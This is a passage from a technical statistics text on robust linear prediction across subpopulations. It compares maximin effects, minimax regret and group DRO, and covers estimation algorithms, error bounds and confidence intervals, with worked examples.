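In the example, the smallest circle has centre (1, 1) and radius 2, so the minimax regret is 4. The pooled predictor (1, 2) is one unit from the centre, so its largest regret must be at least 5 and is actually 9.

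Mo and colleagues also point out that a new subpopulation whose coefficients equalled the minimax-regret predictor would be the best case for that predictor, with zero regret, whereas one whose coefficients equalled the maximin effect would be one of the worst cases for the maximin effect. Its explained variance would be exactly the guaranteed minimum.

### Solving for the weights

Since both solutions are weighted averages of the subpopulation coefficients, we can search for one weight per subpopulation instead of one coefficient per covariate. Let $G$ be the matrix with entries $G_{kl}=\langle\beta_k,\beta_l\rangle$. Mo and colleagues derive the dual problems, in which the weights $w$ are non-negative and sum to one:

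$$\text{maximin:}\quad\min_w\;w^\top Gw,\qquad\qquad\text{regret:}\quad\max_w\Big\{\sum_kw_kG_{kk}-w^\top Gw\Big\}.$$

The optimal values are the largest worst-case explained variance $V^*$ and the minimax regret $R^*$.

Both the maximin effect and the minimax-regret predictor are least-squares solutions for particular mixtures of the subpopulations. If we mix the subpopulations in proportions $w$, the least-squares coefficients are $\sum_kw_k\beta_k$, and they explain a variance of $w^\top Gw$. The maximin effect is thus the least-squares solution for the mixture in which the covariates explain the least variance. The regret objective equals $\sum_kw_k\|\beta_k-\sum_lw_l\beta_l\|_\Sigma^2$, the variance of the coefficient vectors around their weighted mean, so the minimax-regret predictor is the least-squares solution for the mixture in which the coefficients vary the most.

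In the example,

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}10&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With weight $w$ on subpopulation 1, the maximin objective is $16w^2-8w+2$. Its minimum is at $w=1/4$, so the weights are (1/4, 3/4), the value is 1 and the solution is

$$\tfrac14(1,3)+\tfrac34(1,-1)=(1,0).$$

The regret objective $16w(1-w)$ is largest at $w=1/2$, so the weights are (1/2, 1/2), the value is 4 and the solution is (1, 1).

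For two subpopulations there is also a closed formula for the maximin weight, which Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, gives as

$$w_1=\frac{G_{22}-G_{12}}{G_{11}+G_{22}-2G_{12}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here it gives $4/16=1/4$ again. A cut-off applies when the closest point is an end of the segment, in which case one subpopulation determines the maximin effect alone.

The maximin result extends beyond linear models. Wang and colleagues replace the coefficient vectors with arbitrary regression functions and measure the length of a function by its mean squared prediction. The solution is again the shortest weighted average of these functions. Their theorem also holds when the analyst restricts the weights to any convex set, in which case the solution is the shortest function in a smaller part of the hull.

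### What a zero maximin effect means

The maximin effect is zero exactly when the hull contains zero. Some weights then satisfy $\sum_kw_k\beta_k=0$, so the covariates would have no linear association with the response in a mixture of the subpopulations in these proportions. No linear predictor can do better than predicting zero in that mixture, so none can do better in every subpopulation.

The covariates can still be useful. Suppose there is one covariate, with coefficient 3 in one subpopulation and −1 in another. It is informative in both, but its coefficient is zero in a mixture of one part of the first and three parts of the second. Anyone who knew which subpopulation a new case came from could make good predictions.

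### Maximin effects as shared associations

Bühlmann and Meinshausen interpret the maximin effect as the part of the association that all subpopulations share. Minimising the length of a weighted average removes components that can cancel, but no choice of weights can remove a coefficient that is the same in every subpopulation. In the earlier example with coefficients $(1,\eta)$ and $\eta$ between −4 and 6, the maximin effect is (1, 0), and its explained variance is 1 for every $\eta$.

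They also simulated 50 recordings of a signal over time. Each contained the same two frequency components, plus noise and seven other frequencies chosen at random from 100, with random phases. Pooling the recordings gave an estimate that hardly resembled the common signal, but the maximin estimate matched it closely. This setup favoured the maximin effect because a random phase can turn a component in any direction, so the unwanted components could cancel.

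Guo states a more general version of this reading for individual covariates. If a covariate's coefficients are non-zero and have the same sign in all subpopulations, its maximin effect is also non-zero. This follows from the geometry, since an average of numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. Guo applied the idea to genetic data on the growth of yeast colonies in different media. Some genetic variants had a significant effect in one medium but no significant maximin effect, which can happen when the effect is close to zero or reversed in another medium.

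The converse does not hold. Meinshausen and Bühlmann write that the maximin effect sets effects of varying sign to zero, which is true in their example but not in general. Suppose the coefficient vectors are (1, 3) and (3, −1), and the covariates are uncorrelated with unit variance. The point closest to zero on the segment between the vectors is (2, 1), so the second covariate keeps a coefficient of 1 even though its sign differs between them. Correlation between the covariates can also make such a coefficient nonzero. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 would change the maximin effect from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5). The minimax-regret predictor would stay at (1, 1), because the midpoint of two vectors is the same under any Gram matrix.

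A non-zero maximin effect also does not prove causation, although Guo suggests that a stable sign might allow some causal interpretation. In the earlier thermometer example, the reading had a positive coefficient with both instruments but no effect on the room's temperature.

What counts as shared depends on the baseline. If we maximise the smallest improvement over a baseline predictor $b_0$ instead of over zero, the same proof shows that the solution is the point of the hull closest to $b_0$. In the running example, the baseline (0, 4) gives (1, 3), and (0, −2) gives (1, −1). Changing the baseline can therefore move the second coefficient anywhere from −1 to 3. The first coefficient is always 1 because it is equal in the two subpopulations.

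### Shifting all the coefficients

The role of the baseline also explains why minimax regret is regression equivariant and the maximin effect is not. Adding $X^\top\delta$ to the response adds $\delta$ to every subpopulation's coefficients, which moves the centre of their smallest enclosing ellipsoid by $\delta$. The hull also moves by $\delta$, but the origin does not, so a different point of the hull may be closest to the origin.

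Mo and colleagues illustrate this with one covariate of variance 1 and coefficients 1 and −1. After a shift by $\delta$, the coefficients are $\delta+1$ and $\delta-1$, and the hull is the interval between them. The solutions are

$$\beta_{\text{maximin}}=\operatorname{sign}(\delta)\max(|\delta|-1,0),\qquad\beta_{\text{regret}}=\delta.$$

The maximin effect is zero until the shift $\delta$ exceeds 1 in absolute value, and then equals the coefficient closer to zero. At $\delta=0.9$, for example, the coefficients are 1.9 and −0.1, and the maximin effect is zero because of the very weak negative association in one subpopulation. At $\delta=1.5$, the coefficients are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximin effect is 0.5, as it would be even if the larger coefficient were 250.

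The maximin formula has the same form as the formula that the lasso, a penalised regression method, uses to shrink a single coefficient. Mo and colleagues question why anyone would want such shrinkage here, especially with few covariates. Methods like the lasso usually rely on prior knowledge that many coefficients are zero, which differences between subpopulations do not provide.

But the maximin effect shrinks for another reason, to protect the subpopulation with the weaker association. At $\delta=1.5$, explained variance there is 0.25 for the maximin effect and −0.75 for the minimax-regret predictor. In the other subpopulation, the values are 2.25 and 5.25, respectively. Whether the shrinkage is worthwhile depends on how much it matters to do no worse than predicting zero in every subpopulation.

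Equivariance also makes a minimax-regret solution easier to interpret. Mo and colleagues split each coefficient vector into a common part $\mu$ and a deviation $\tau_k$. The minimax-regret predictor is $\mu$ plus the minimax-regret predictor for the deviations alone. The common part therefore does not affect which subpopulations are the worst cases. In the one-covariate example, both subpopulations are worst cases for every $\delta$.

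### Adding a third subpopulation

Suppose that the running example gains a third subpopulation with coefficients (−1, 0). The hull is now a triangle that contains zero, since

$$\tfrac18(1,3)+\tfrac38(1,-1)+\tfrac12(-1,0)=(0,0).$$

The maximin effect moves from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the guaranteed explained variance falls from 1 to 0. The minimax-regret predictor moves only from (1, 1) to (0.75, 1), and its largest regret rises from 4 to 4.0625. All three coefficient vectors now lie on the boundary of the smallest circle.

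Other third subpopulations can have very different effects:

| Third subpopulation | Maximin effect | Guaranteed explained variance | Minimax-regret predictor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 11) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 5) | 36 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.2 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.75, 1) | 4.0625 |

A new subpopulation with coefficients $b$ leaves the maximin effect unchanged if $\langle\beta^*,b\rangle\ge\|\beta^*\|_\Sigma^2$. In the example, this means that its first coefficient is at least 1, whatever the second is. The new subpopulation leaves the minimax-regret predictor unchanged if $b$ lies inside the current ellipsoid. Adding (1, 11) changes only the minimax-regret predictor, and adding (0, 1) changes only the maximin effect, so neither criterion is always more stable.

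Bühlmann and Meinshausen regard the maximin effect's behaviour as excellent robustness, because no contamination, however extreme, can push it further from zero. Even if the coefficients were unbounded and could be $(1,t)$ for every real number $t$, the maximin effect would still be (1, 0), whereas every predictor would have infinite worst-case regret. This robustness protects against large, misleading coefficients but does not keep a real signal from disappearing. If the subpopulation (−1, 0) is a data error, such as a reversed sign on the first covariate, it has erased a gain that was available in both real subpopulations. The minimax-regret predictor hardly changes, and its explained variances in the two real subpopulations go from 6 and −2 to about 5.94 and −2.06.

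Mo and colleagues see the same shrinkage as a loss of information. However, if the third subpopulation is real, zero is the correct maximin solution. The minimax-regret predictor has an explained variance of about −3.06 there, so its users would do better without it. A zero maximin effect is therefore a good reason to examine the subpopulations that cause it before choosing a predictor. The dual weights, here 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, help to find them. Leaving out any one of the three subpopulations makes the maximin effect non-zero again.

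### How much one criterion loses under the other

The geometry also explains why the minimax-regret predictor loses at most $R^*$ in worst-case explained variance. Write its explained variance in subpopulation $k$ as the signal minus the regret:

$$V_{\beta_k}(\beta_{\text{regret}})=\|\beta_k\|_\Sigma^2-\|\beta_{\text{regret}}-\beta_k\|_\Sigma^2\ge V^*-R^*.$$

The signal is at least $V^*$ because $\beta_k$ lies in the hull and $V^*$ is the smallest squared length of any point in the hull. The regret is at most $R^*$ by definition. Adding the third subpopulation (−1, 0) to the running example raises the loss from 3 to 3.0625 and the bound from 4 to 4.0625.

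No smaller multiple of $R^*$ would work as a general bound. In the one-covariate example with $\delta=1.5$, the minimax regret is 1, and the worst-case explained variance drops from 0.25 to −0.75, a loss of exactly 1.

The maximin effect and all the subpopulation coefficients lie inside the smallest enclosing ellipsoid, so the distance between any two of them is at most its diameter. The regret of the maximin effect is therefore at most $4R^*$, four times the minimax regret. It is 9 in the running example, where the limit is 16, and it reaches the limit in the one-covariate example with $\delta=1.5$.

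## Estimating the predictor when subpopulations are known

In practice an analyst has to estimate the coefficients $\beta_k$ and Gram matrices $\Sigma_k$ from a sample of $n_k$ observations in each subpopulation. The natural estimates are the least-squares fit $\hat\beta_k$ and the sample Gram matrix $\hat\Sigma_k$, which is the average of $X_iX_i^\top$ over the sample. Mo and colleagues show that minimising the largest regret in the sample is then the same as solving

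$$\min_\beta\max_k\|\beta-\hat\beta_k\|_{\hat\Sigma_k}^2.$$

The maximin effect needs only the same summaries, and group DRO also needs the residual variances. A hospital could therefore share one vector and one matrix without sharing its patients' records.

Sampling error affects the criteria differently. For a fixed $\beta$, the sample explained variance

$$\hat V_k(\beta)=\frac{2}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}Y_iX_i^\top\beta-\beta^\top\hat\Sigma_k\beta$$

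is correct on average. The sample regret is too high on average, because the noise in $\hat\beta_k$ adds to its distance from $\beta$. In a standard linear model with $p$ covariates the excess is $\sigma_k^2p/n_k$, which is 0.5 for ten covariates, a noise variance of 5 and 100 observations. So although noise has no influence on minimax regret in the population, a small and noisy subpopulation can look more unusual in the sample than it really is, and pull the fit towards itself.

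### The penalised maximin estimator

Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate the maximin effect by minimising

$$\max_k\big\{-\hat V_k(\beta)\big\}+\lambda\|\beta\|_q.$$

The second term is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small when there are many covariates. With $q=1$ it is the sum of their absolute values, as in the lasso, and sets many of them to exactly zero. With $q=2$ it is the length of the coefficient vector, as in ridge regression. If every subpopulation has far more observations than there are covariates, $\lambda$ can be zero. Otherwise, the analyst holds back some observations from each subpopulation and picks the $\lambda$ with the highest worst-case explained variance on them.

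The objective is convex, so general-purpose solvers can find the minimum. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also describe a way to compute it with ordinary regression software:

1. Fit a penalised least-squares regression with equal weights on all observations.
2. Compute the explained variance $\hat V_k$ of this fit in each subpopulation.
3. Give each observation in subpopulation $k$ a weight proportional to $\hat V_k^{\zeta-1}$, where $\zeta$ is a number below 1, so that poorly explained subpopulations count for more.
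4. Refit with the new weights and repeat for a few rounds.

The method approximates the worst case only as $\zeta$ goes to minus infinity. They used $\zeta=0.01$ for the exchange-rate data because they took this to happen as $\zeta$ approaches zero. Near zero, the weights correspond to maximising the product of the explained variances. In the running example, with samples of equal size, the product is largest at about (1, 0.14), where the smallest explained variance is 0.71 instead of 1. Using $\zeta=-10$ would give about (1, 0.01), where the smallest explained variance is about 0.97.

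The weights also make sense only when all explained variances are positive. In the example, the first fit is (1, 1), which has an explained variance of −2 in subpopulation 2, so the procedure fails in its first round. A general convex solver is safer than this procedure.

For very large problems there is a shortcut. As $\lambda$ approaches the value at which all coefficients vanish, the quadratic term becomes negligible. With the lasso penalty, the direction of the estimate then comes from a linear programme:

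$$\min_\beta\|\beta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\beta^\top c_k\ge1\text{ for every }k,$$

where $c_k$ is the average of $X_iY_i$ in subpopulation $k$. The analyst then rescales the result to the best length. In the running example $c_1=(1,3)$ and $c_2=(1,-1)$, and the programme returns (1, 0), the exact maximin effect. This will not happen in general, since the shortcut ignores correlations between covariates.

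The shortcut needs only $p$ numbers per subpopulation instead of a $p\times p$ matrix. On text data with up to 4.3 million covariates, the ridge version with a fixed number of groups was up to a thousand times faster than cross-validated pooled ridge regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend the shortcut as a quick first estimate or for very noisy data, where a heavy penalty is reasonable anyway.

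### Magging

Magging, short for maximin aggregating, uses the fact that the maximin effect is the point of the convex hull closest to zero when the subpopulations share a Gram matrix. Bühlmann and Meinshausen proceed as follows:

1. Fit a regression separately in each subpopulation, by least squares or any other method.
2. Estimate the common Gram matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from all the covariates, and compute $\hat G_{kl}=\hat\beta_k^\top\hat\Sigma\hat\beta_l$ for every pair of subpopulations.
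3. Find the non-negative weights $w$, summing to one, that minimise $w^\top\hat Gw$.
4. Use $\sum_kw_k\hat\beta_k$ as the predictor.

Suppose the separate fits in the running example are (1.1, 2.9) and (0.9, −1.2), and $\hat\Sigma$ is the identity. The weights are then about 0.28 and 0.72, and the estimate is (0.96, −0.05), close to the true maximin effect of (1, 0).

The separate fits can run in parallel on different machines. Step 3 is a quadratic programme with one unknown per subpopulation, however many covariates there are, and Bühlmann and Meinshausen solve it with a few lines of R. Their solver requires $\hat G$ to be positive definite. If it is not, for example because two fits coincide, they add a small constant to its diagonal. The method also works for non-linear regressions.

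### A first-order algorithm for minimax regret

The largest regret is a convex function of $\beta$, but it has kinks where two subpopulations tie for it. The solution usually lies at such a tie. Simple gradient methods do badly there, because a step that lowers the regret of one tied subpopulation often raises the regret of the other.

Mo and colleagues avoid this by looking at all the subpopulations in every step. They first fit each subpopulation separately to find its lowest risk. From a starting vector $\beta$, they then repeat three steps:

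1. Compute the regret $Q_k$ in each subpopulation and its gradient $g_k$, the direction in which it rises fastest.
2. Find the weights $w$, non-negative and summing to one, that maximise
$$\sum_kw_kQ_k-\frac{1}{2L}\Big\|\sum_kw_kg_k\Big\|^2.$$
3. Replace $\beta$ by $\beta-\frac1L\sum_kw_kg_k$.

Here $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the risks. The quadratic programme in step 2 comes from approximating each regret by a linear function, adding a penalty for large steps, and minimising the largest of the resulting functions.

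In the running example, we can start from the pooled predictor (1, 2). The regrets there are 1 and 9, the gradients are (0, −2) and (0, 6), and $L=2$. The best weights are 1/2 and 1/2, and the first step reaches the solution, (1, 1).

It usually takes longer. If the curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$, Mo and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the bound on the squared distance to the solution by $(L-\mu)/(L+\mu)$. For two unit-variance covariates with correlation 0.9, this factor is 0.9, so reducing the bound a hundredfold takes 44 steps. The algorithm also handles other smooth, strongly convex losses and does not require the subpopulations to share a Gram matrix.

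### Faster solvers for group DRO

Group DRO has a similar objective without the baselines, and recent work has reduced the computation needed to solve it for large numbers of subpopulations. Interior-point methods, the standard tool for such problems, solve a sequence of linear systems, and the known bound on their number grows with the square root of the number of subpopulations $K$. Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, point out that this growth is wasteful. Listing every subpopulation four times doubles the bound but leaves the problem unchanged.

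Their algorithm relies on block Lewis weights, a geometric construction that relates the worst-group problem to a suitably chosen least-squares problem. To bring the largest root-mean-squared error within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the optimum, it needs about

$$\min(p,K)^{1/3}\,\varepsilon^{-2/3}$$

linear systems, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when no covariate is redundant. For 10,000 subpopulations, ten covariates and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 10, compared with 100 for the interior-point bound. Gradient methods have cheaper steps, but they may need many more of them if the covariates have very different scales or strong correlations. The new method does not have this weakness.

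The logarithmic factors can be large, since one of them is raised to the power 14/3, so these figures show how the amount of computation grows but cannot predict running times. Interior-point methods also remain better for very precise solutions, because their computation grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. There is little to gain with a hundred hospitals and a dozen covariates, because the old bound is already small.

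Manoj and Patel also minimise $\sum_kR_k^{s/2}$ for a chosen power $s\ge2$, which gives a compromise between the average and the worst case. In the running example, $s=2$ gives (1, 1), $s=4$ gives about (1, 0.73), and the solution approaches the group DRO predictor (1, 0.5) as $s$ grows.

### An error bound for the maximin estimator

All these algorithms solve the sample problem, whose solution differs from that of the population problem. Meinshausen and Bühlmann bound how far their estimator falls short of $V^*$, the best worst-case explained variance in the population. They replace the penalty by a cap $\kappa$ on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which must be at least as large as this sum in every subpopulation. For subpopulations with a common Gram matrix and $m$ observations each, the worst-case explained variance of the estimate is at least

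$$V^*-6D\kappa^2-4e\kappa.$$

Here $D$ is the largest error in any entry of any sample Gram matrix, and $e$ is the largest absolute value, in any subpopulation, of the average product of a covariate and the noise. The proof bounds the difference between the sample and population explained variances by $3D\kappa^2+2e\kappa$ for every $\beta$ within the cap. This error can count twice, because it can make the estimate look better than it is and the true maximin effect look worse.

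If the covariates lie between −1 and 1 and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left[6\kappa^2\sqrt{2\log\frac{2p^2K}{\alpha}}+4\sigma\kappa\sqrt{2\log\frac{2pK}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\alpha}}\right].$$

With 10,000 observations in 10 equal subpopulations, 10 covariates and 95% confidence, $m=1{,}000$ and the bound on the shortfall is about $0.87\kappa^2+0.49\sigma\kappa$. This is very loose. With such covariates, no prediction within the cap can exceed $\kappa$ in size, so $V^*$ is at most $\kappa^2$, and the first term alone is about 87% of that maximum. If $\sigma$ exceeds about $0.26\kappa$, the bound cannot guarantee that the estimate beats always predicting zero.

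The estimator does much better than the bound suggests. Suppose that the covariates in the running example are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that we have 1,000 observations from each subpopulation. If we use the larger noise variance, 5, for both subpopulations, the bound on the shortfall is about 14, although $V^*$ is only 1. By a rough calculation of the sampling errors, the average shortfall is near 0.1. The bound falls below 1 only with about 184,000 observations per subpopulation.

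The formula is more useful for showing what accuracy depends on. The number of covariates and the number of subpopulations enter only through logarithms, but the sample size enters through $m$. If the subpopulations differ in size, $m$ becomes the size of the smallest. With only 100 observations in the smallest of the ten subpopulations, the allowed shortfall would rise to $2.8\kappa^2+1.5\sigma\kappa$, even if the other nine had millions. This happens because, under a worst-case criterion, one badly measured subpopulation can decide the result. The bound overstates the problem when the smallest subpopulation is far from the worst case, because errors there then hardly matter.

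Bühlmann and Meinshausen also state a bound on the squared distance between the magging estimate and the maximin effect. If every separate fit has a squared error of at most $\eta_1$ and every entry of the sample Gram matrices has an error of at most $\eta_2$, their bound is $6\eta_1+4\eta_2\kappa^2$. It does not hold in general. The proof bounds the difference between two squared lengths by the squared length of the difference, which is wrong for the numbers 10 and 9, for example.

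For example, suppose the Gram matrix is known to be the identity and the true coefficients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), so the maximin effect is (10, 0). If the fits are (9.8, 1) and (10, −1), the larger squared error is 0.04, and the bound would be 0.24. But magging gives about (9.8, 0.98), at a squared distance of 1 from the maximin effect. The error in the first fit slightly tilts the segment between the two fits, which moves the point closest to zero almost to one end. A valid bound derived the same way needs an extra term proportional to $\sqrt{\eta_1}$. The predictions are affected much less than the coefficients, since the worst-case explained variance falls only from 100 to about 97.

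### An error bound for minimax regret

Mo and colleagues bound how far the largest regret of their estimate exceeds the minimax regret $R^*$. Under conditions that include a bounded, strongly convex loss, the excess is at most

$$4\sqrt{3R^*}\,r+(4+2\sqrt6)\,r^2$$

with high probability. The quantity $r$ is of the order $\sqrt{(p+\log K)/n_{\min}}$, ignoring further logarithms, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest subpopulation. As with the maximin effect, a large total sample does not make up for one small subpopulation.

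The bound shrinks faster with more data if the subpopulations all have the same coefficients, because then $R^*=0$ and only the $r^2$ term remains. In that case, the bound is 0.09 for $r=0.1$, and four times as much data reduces it to 0.02. In the running example, $R^*$ is 4, and the same increase in data reduces the bound only from 1.47 to 0.72.

The geometry explains the difference. An estimate at distance $d$ from the centre of the smallest enclosing ellipsoid has a largest regret of at most

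$$\big(\sqrt{R^*}+d\big)^2=R^*+2\sqrt{R^*}\,d+d^2.$$

When the ellipsoid shrinks to a point, a small error increases the loss only by its square. Otherwise, the error also moves the estimate further from a subpopulation already at the ellipsoid's edge, and the increase is proportional to $d$.

### When covariate distributions differ

Magging is restricted to weighted averages of the separate fits, so it can miss the worst-case solution when covariate distributions differ. Suppose two subpopulations have equal noise, coefficients (2, 0) and (0, 2), and uncorrelated covariates. The covariate variances are 4 and 1 in subpopulation 1, and 1 and 4 in subpopulation 2. The signals are equal, so all three worst-case criteria have the same solution, (1.6, 1.6), with a regret of 3.2 in both subpopulations. This solution is not a weighted average of (2, 0) and (0, 2), because the entries of any such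 average sum to 2. Magging instead selects (1, 1), the best of the averages, which has a regret of 5.

The solution has large coefficients on both covariates because each covariate matters most in the subpopulation where its coefficient is large. An error in the first coefficient matters four times as much in subpopulation 1 as in subpopulation 2, and weighting each fit by a scalar cannot account for this difference. Mo and colleagues show that the solution is still the least-squares fit to some mixture of the subpopulations, here an equal mixture. The penalised maximin estimator and the algorithm for minimax regret both use a separate Gram matrix for each subpopulation, so they target the correct solution. In a random-forest simulation by Freni and colleagues, magging's mean squared distance from the optimal function was about twice that of a method that minimised the largest risk directly.

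### Using covariates from the target population

Sometimes the analyst has covariates, but no responses, from the population where the predictor will be used. For example, a new hospital has records of its patients' symptoms before it knows their outcomes. Guo defines the covariate-shift maximin effect for this situation.

Guo assumes that the relationship between covariates and response in the target population is one of those in the observed subpopulations, or a mixture of them, with unknown proportions. The covariate distribution is that of the target. The covariate-shift maximin effect maximises the smallest explained variance over all these possibilities. Since only one covariate distribution is now involved, the closest-point result applies again, and the solution is the weighted average $\sum_kw_k\beta_k$ that minimises

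$$\Big\|\sum_kw_k\beta_k\Big\|_{\Sigma_Q}^2,$$

where $\Sigma_Q$ is the Gram matrix of the target population. To estimate it we can follow the steps of magging, with $\Sigma_Q$ estimated from the target's covariates.

In the last example, suppose the target's covariates have variances 4 and 1, as in subpopulation 1. The covariate-shift maximin effect is (0.4, 1.6), and it explains a variance of 3.2 under either relationship. The predictor (1.6, 1.6), which was optimal for the original subpopulations, would explain 12.8 under the first relationship but −6.4 under the second. It was safe for the original subpopulations only because the second relationship never occurred there with a highly variable first covariate.

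Unlike the earlier results, the method assumes that each subpopulation's average response is linear in the covariates. If the true relationship is curved, the best linear coefficients depend on the distribution of the covariates, so the $\beta_k$ from the original subpopulations may be wrong for the target.

### Why the maximin estimate can lack a normal distribution

A standard confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate. This works if the estimate is approximately normal around the true value. Guo shows that the maximin estimate may not be normal, even in large samples where the estimates of all the coefficients and Gram matrices are.

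One cause is that the weights cannot be negative. If the coefficients of subpopulation 2 in the running example are changed from (1, −1) to (1, 0), the point closest to zero on the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 3) is the end (1, 0), so the true weight on subpopulation 1 is exactly zero. Sampling error tilts the segment slightly, so the estimated weight is zero in about half of all samples and positive in the other half, with no negative estimates to offset the positive ones. Its distribution is a spike at zero plus half of a bell curve. Roughly the same happens when the true weight is positive but no larger than its sampling error.

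The other cause is that subpopulations may have similar coefficients. For two subpopulations, the formula for the weight has the squared distance between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in its denominator. If this distance is close to zero, small errors in the coefficients lead to large errors in the weight, as in the example where magging returned (9.8, 0.98). In one of Guo's simulations, the estimated weights were concentrated near 0 and 1.

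Neither subsampling nor a bootstrap with smaller resamples gives valid confidence intervals in Guo's simulations. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by re-estimating on resampled data, and is commonly used when an estimator's distribution is nonstandard.

### Confidence regions from a normal approximation

The first confidence regions for maximin effects assumed normality. In *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2018) treat the magging estimate as a smooth function of the separate fits and the sample Gram matrix. They approximate this function linearly near the true values, which gives a normal distribution for the estimate and an ellipsoidal confidence region for the whole coefficient vector.

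The approximation requires that the weights are unique, that at least two of them are positive, and that every subpopulation on the face of the hull that contains the maximin effect has a positive weight. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that exact violations have probability zero if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. They exclude the case of a single positive weight mainly to keep the notation simple. However, near-violations can occur with positive probability, and in a finite sample they cause much the same problems.

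Their simulations show slow convergence even when the assumptions hold. In one design there were as many subpopulations as covariates, and each subpopulation had a coefficient of 1 on a different covariate and 0 on the rest. The regions should have contained the true maximin effect in 95% of cases:

| Covariates | 100 observations per subpopulation | 500 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 95% | 95% |
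| 20 | 72% | 90% | 94% |
| 80 | 57% | 50% | 92% |

In two designs that violated the assumptions, coverage was usually too high, often close to 100%. The estimated variance can become very large when some of the fits are close together, and the confidence regions are then valid but uninformative. Exceptions to the high coverage included a setting with 80 covariates and 100 observations per subpopulation, where the estimate was strongly biased towards zero and coverage was zero.

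### Intervals from sampled weights

Guo's method separates the two sources of uncertainty. If we knew the true weights, the maximin prediction at a given covariate vector $x$ would be a fixed weighted average of the predictions $x^\top\beta_k$, and a standard interval would work. Only the weights cause difficulty, and they depend on the data through the matrix $G$ with entries $\beta_k^\top\Sigma_Q\beta_l$. The estimate of this matrix is approximately normal after a correction for the bias that the lasso introduces. The procedure then has four steps:

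1. Draw many random matrices, 500 by default, from a normal distribution around the estimate of $G$, and discard the most extreme draws.
2. Compute the maximin weights for each remaining matrix.
3. For each set of weights, treat it as correct and compute a standard confidence interval for the weighted average of the predictions.
4. Take the union of all these intervals.

With enough draws, one of the random matrices will nearly cancel the estimation error in $G$. The weights computed from that draw are then close to the true weights, and its interval contains the true value with close to the intended probability. We can't tell which draw this is, but the union includes its interval. Setting $x$ to 1 for one covariate and 0 for all others gives an interval for that covariate's coefficient.

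Unlike the confidence regions of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, these intervals do not require the maximin estimate to be asymptotically normal. They also allow more covariates than observations and a target population with a different covariate distribution. But they cover only one coefficient or prediction at a time, and they are conservative because the union contains many intervals besides the right one. For nominal 95% intervals, the default settings guarantee at least 94% coverage in large samples but set no upper bound on it.

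That guarantee requires enough draws, and the number needed grows very fast with the number of subpopulations. The matrix $G$ has $K(K+1)/2$ separate entries, and the random draws have to come close to the truth in all of them at once. At the rate Guo proves, halving the remaining error takes 8 times as many draws for two subpopulations, about 33,000 times as many for five, and $2^{55}$ times as many for ten. With 500 draws and more than a few subpopulations, the evidence for the method comes mainly from simulations.

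Those simulations are encouraging. Guo constructed nine difficult settings, with weights near the boundary, similar coefficients or both. Nominal 95% intervals based on normality covered the true value in 70% to 85% of cases, while the new intervals covered it in 96% to 99%. In a tenth setting without these difficulties, the normal intervals covered it in 94% of cases and the new ones in 99%. The new intervals were 1.35 to 2.03 times as long as the normal ones. Further simulations with 500 covariates and up to ten subpopulations gave similar results, with coverage more often too high than too low.

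The normal intervals have low coverage here because the estimates are biased. Their length is sensible, since Guo used the estimator's actual standard deviation across the simulations, which no analyst would know. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found high coverage when their assumptions failed, but they estimated the variance, and that estimate can be far too large in such cases.

Guo also proposes making the estimate itself more stable by adding $\delta\sum_kw_k^2$ to the objective for the weights, which pulls them towards equality. In one unstable setting, $\delta=2$ roughly halved the length of the intervals. However, the intervals then cover a different quantity, which has a weaker worst-case guarantee. In the running example, $\delta=2$ moves the target from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2) and reduces the smallest explained variance from 1 to 0.56.

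Guo's analysis of the yeast data shows which effects the method can detect, but it cannot test the intervals' coverage because the true maximin effect is unknown. The data cover 1,008 yeast strains, 4,410 genetic markers and five growth media, which serve as the subpopulations. Of ten markers that Guo selected in advance, four had effects of nearly the same sign in all media. Of these, a marker in KRE33, a gene yeast need to survive, had the clearest maximin effect. The intervals for the other three excluded zero only with larger values of $\delta$. None of the remaining six markers had a significant maximin effect.

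The variance formula assumes that errors in different subpopulations are uncorrelated, but the same strains grew in all five media. If some strains grow unusually well in every medium for reasons the markers do not capture, the errors are correlated across media, and the intervals may be too short or too long.

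## What can be guaranteed when subpopulations are latent

The estimators and error bounds for known subpopulations all require a fit or an explained variance for each subpopulation, and an analyst can compute neither without labels. Dividing the data at random and treating the parts as subpopulations does not solve this, because it leads back to pooled least squares.

In the running example, a random group of 1,000 observations contains about 750 from subpopulation 1, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the share from subpopulation 1 is $s$, the group's average coefficients are $(1,4s-1)$, which are almost always close to the pooled solution (1, 2). The worst of 20 such groups has a second coefficient of about 1.9, so the maximin effect over these groups is about (1, 1.9) instead of (1, 0). For the groups' coefficients to reach (1, 0), some group would need at most 250 observations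 from subpopulation 1, which is 36 standard deviations below the average.

The unlabelled data also do not show whether moving away from the pooled solution helps any subpopulation. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a short proof that any predictor whose risks differ from those of the average-risk minimiser has a higher risk in at least one subpopulation, since otherwise its average risk would be below the minimum. Moving from (1, 2) to (1, 0) raises the risk in subpopulation 1 from 2 to 10 and lowers it in subpopulation 2 from 14 to 6, but an analyst without labels sees only that the average risk rises from 5 to 9.

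### Constructed groups and the Pareto condition

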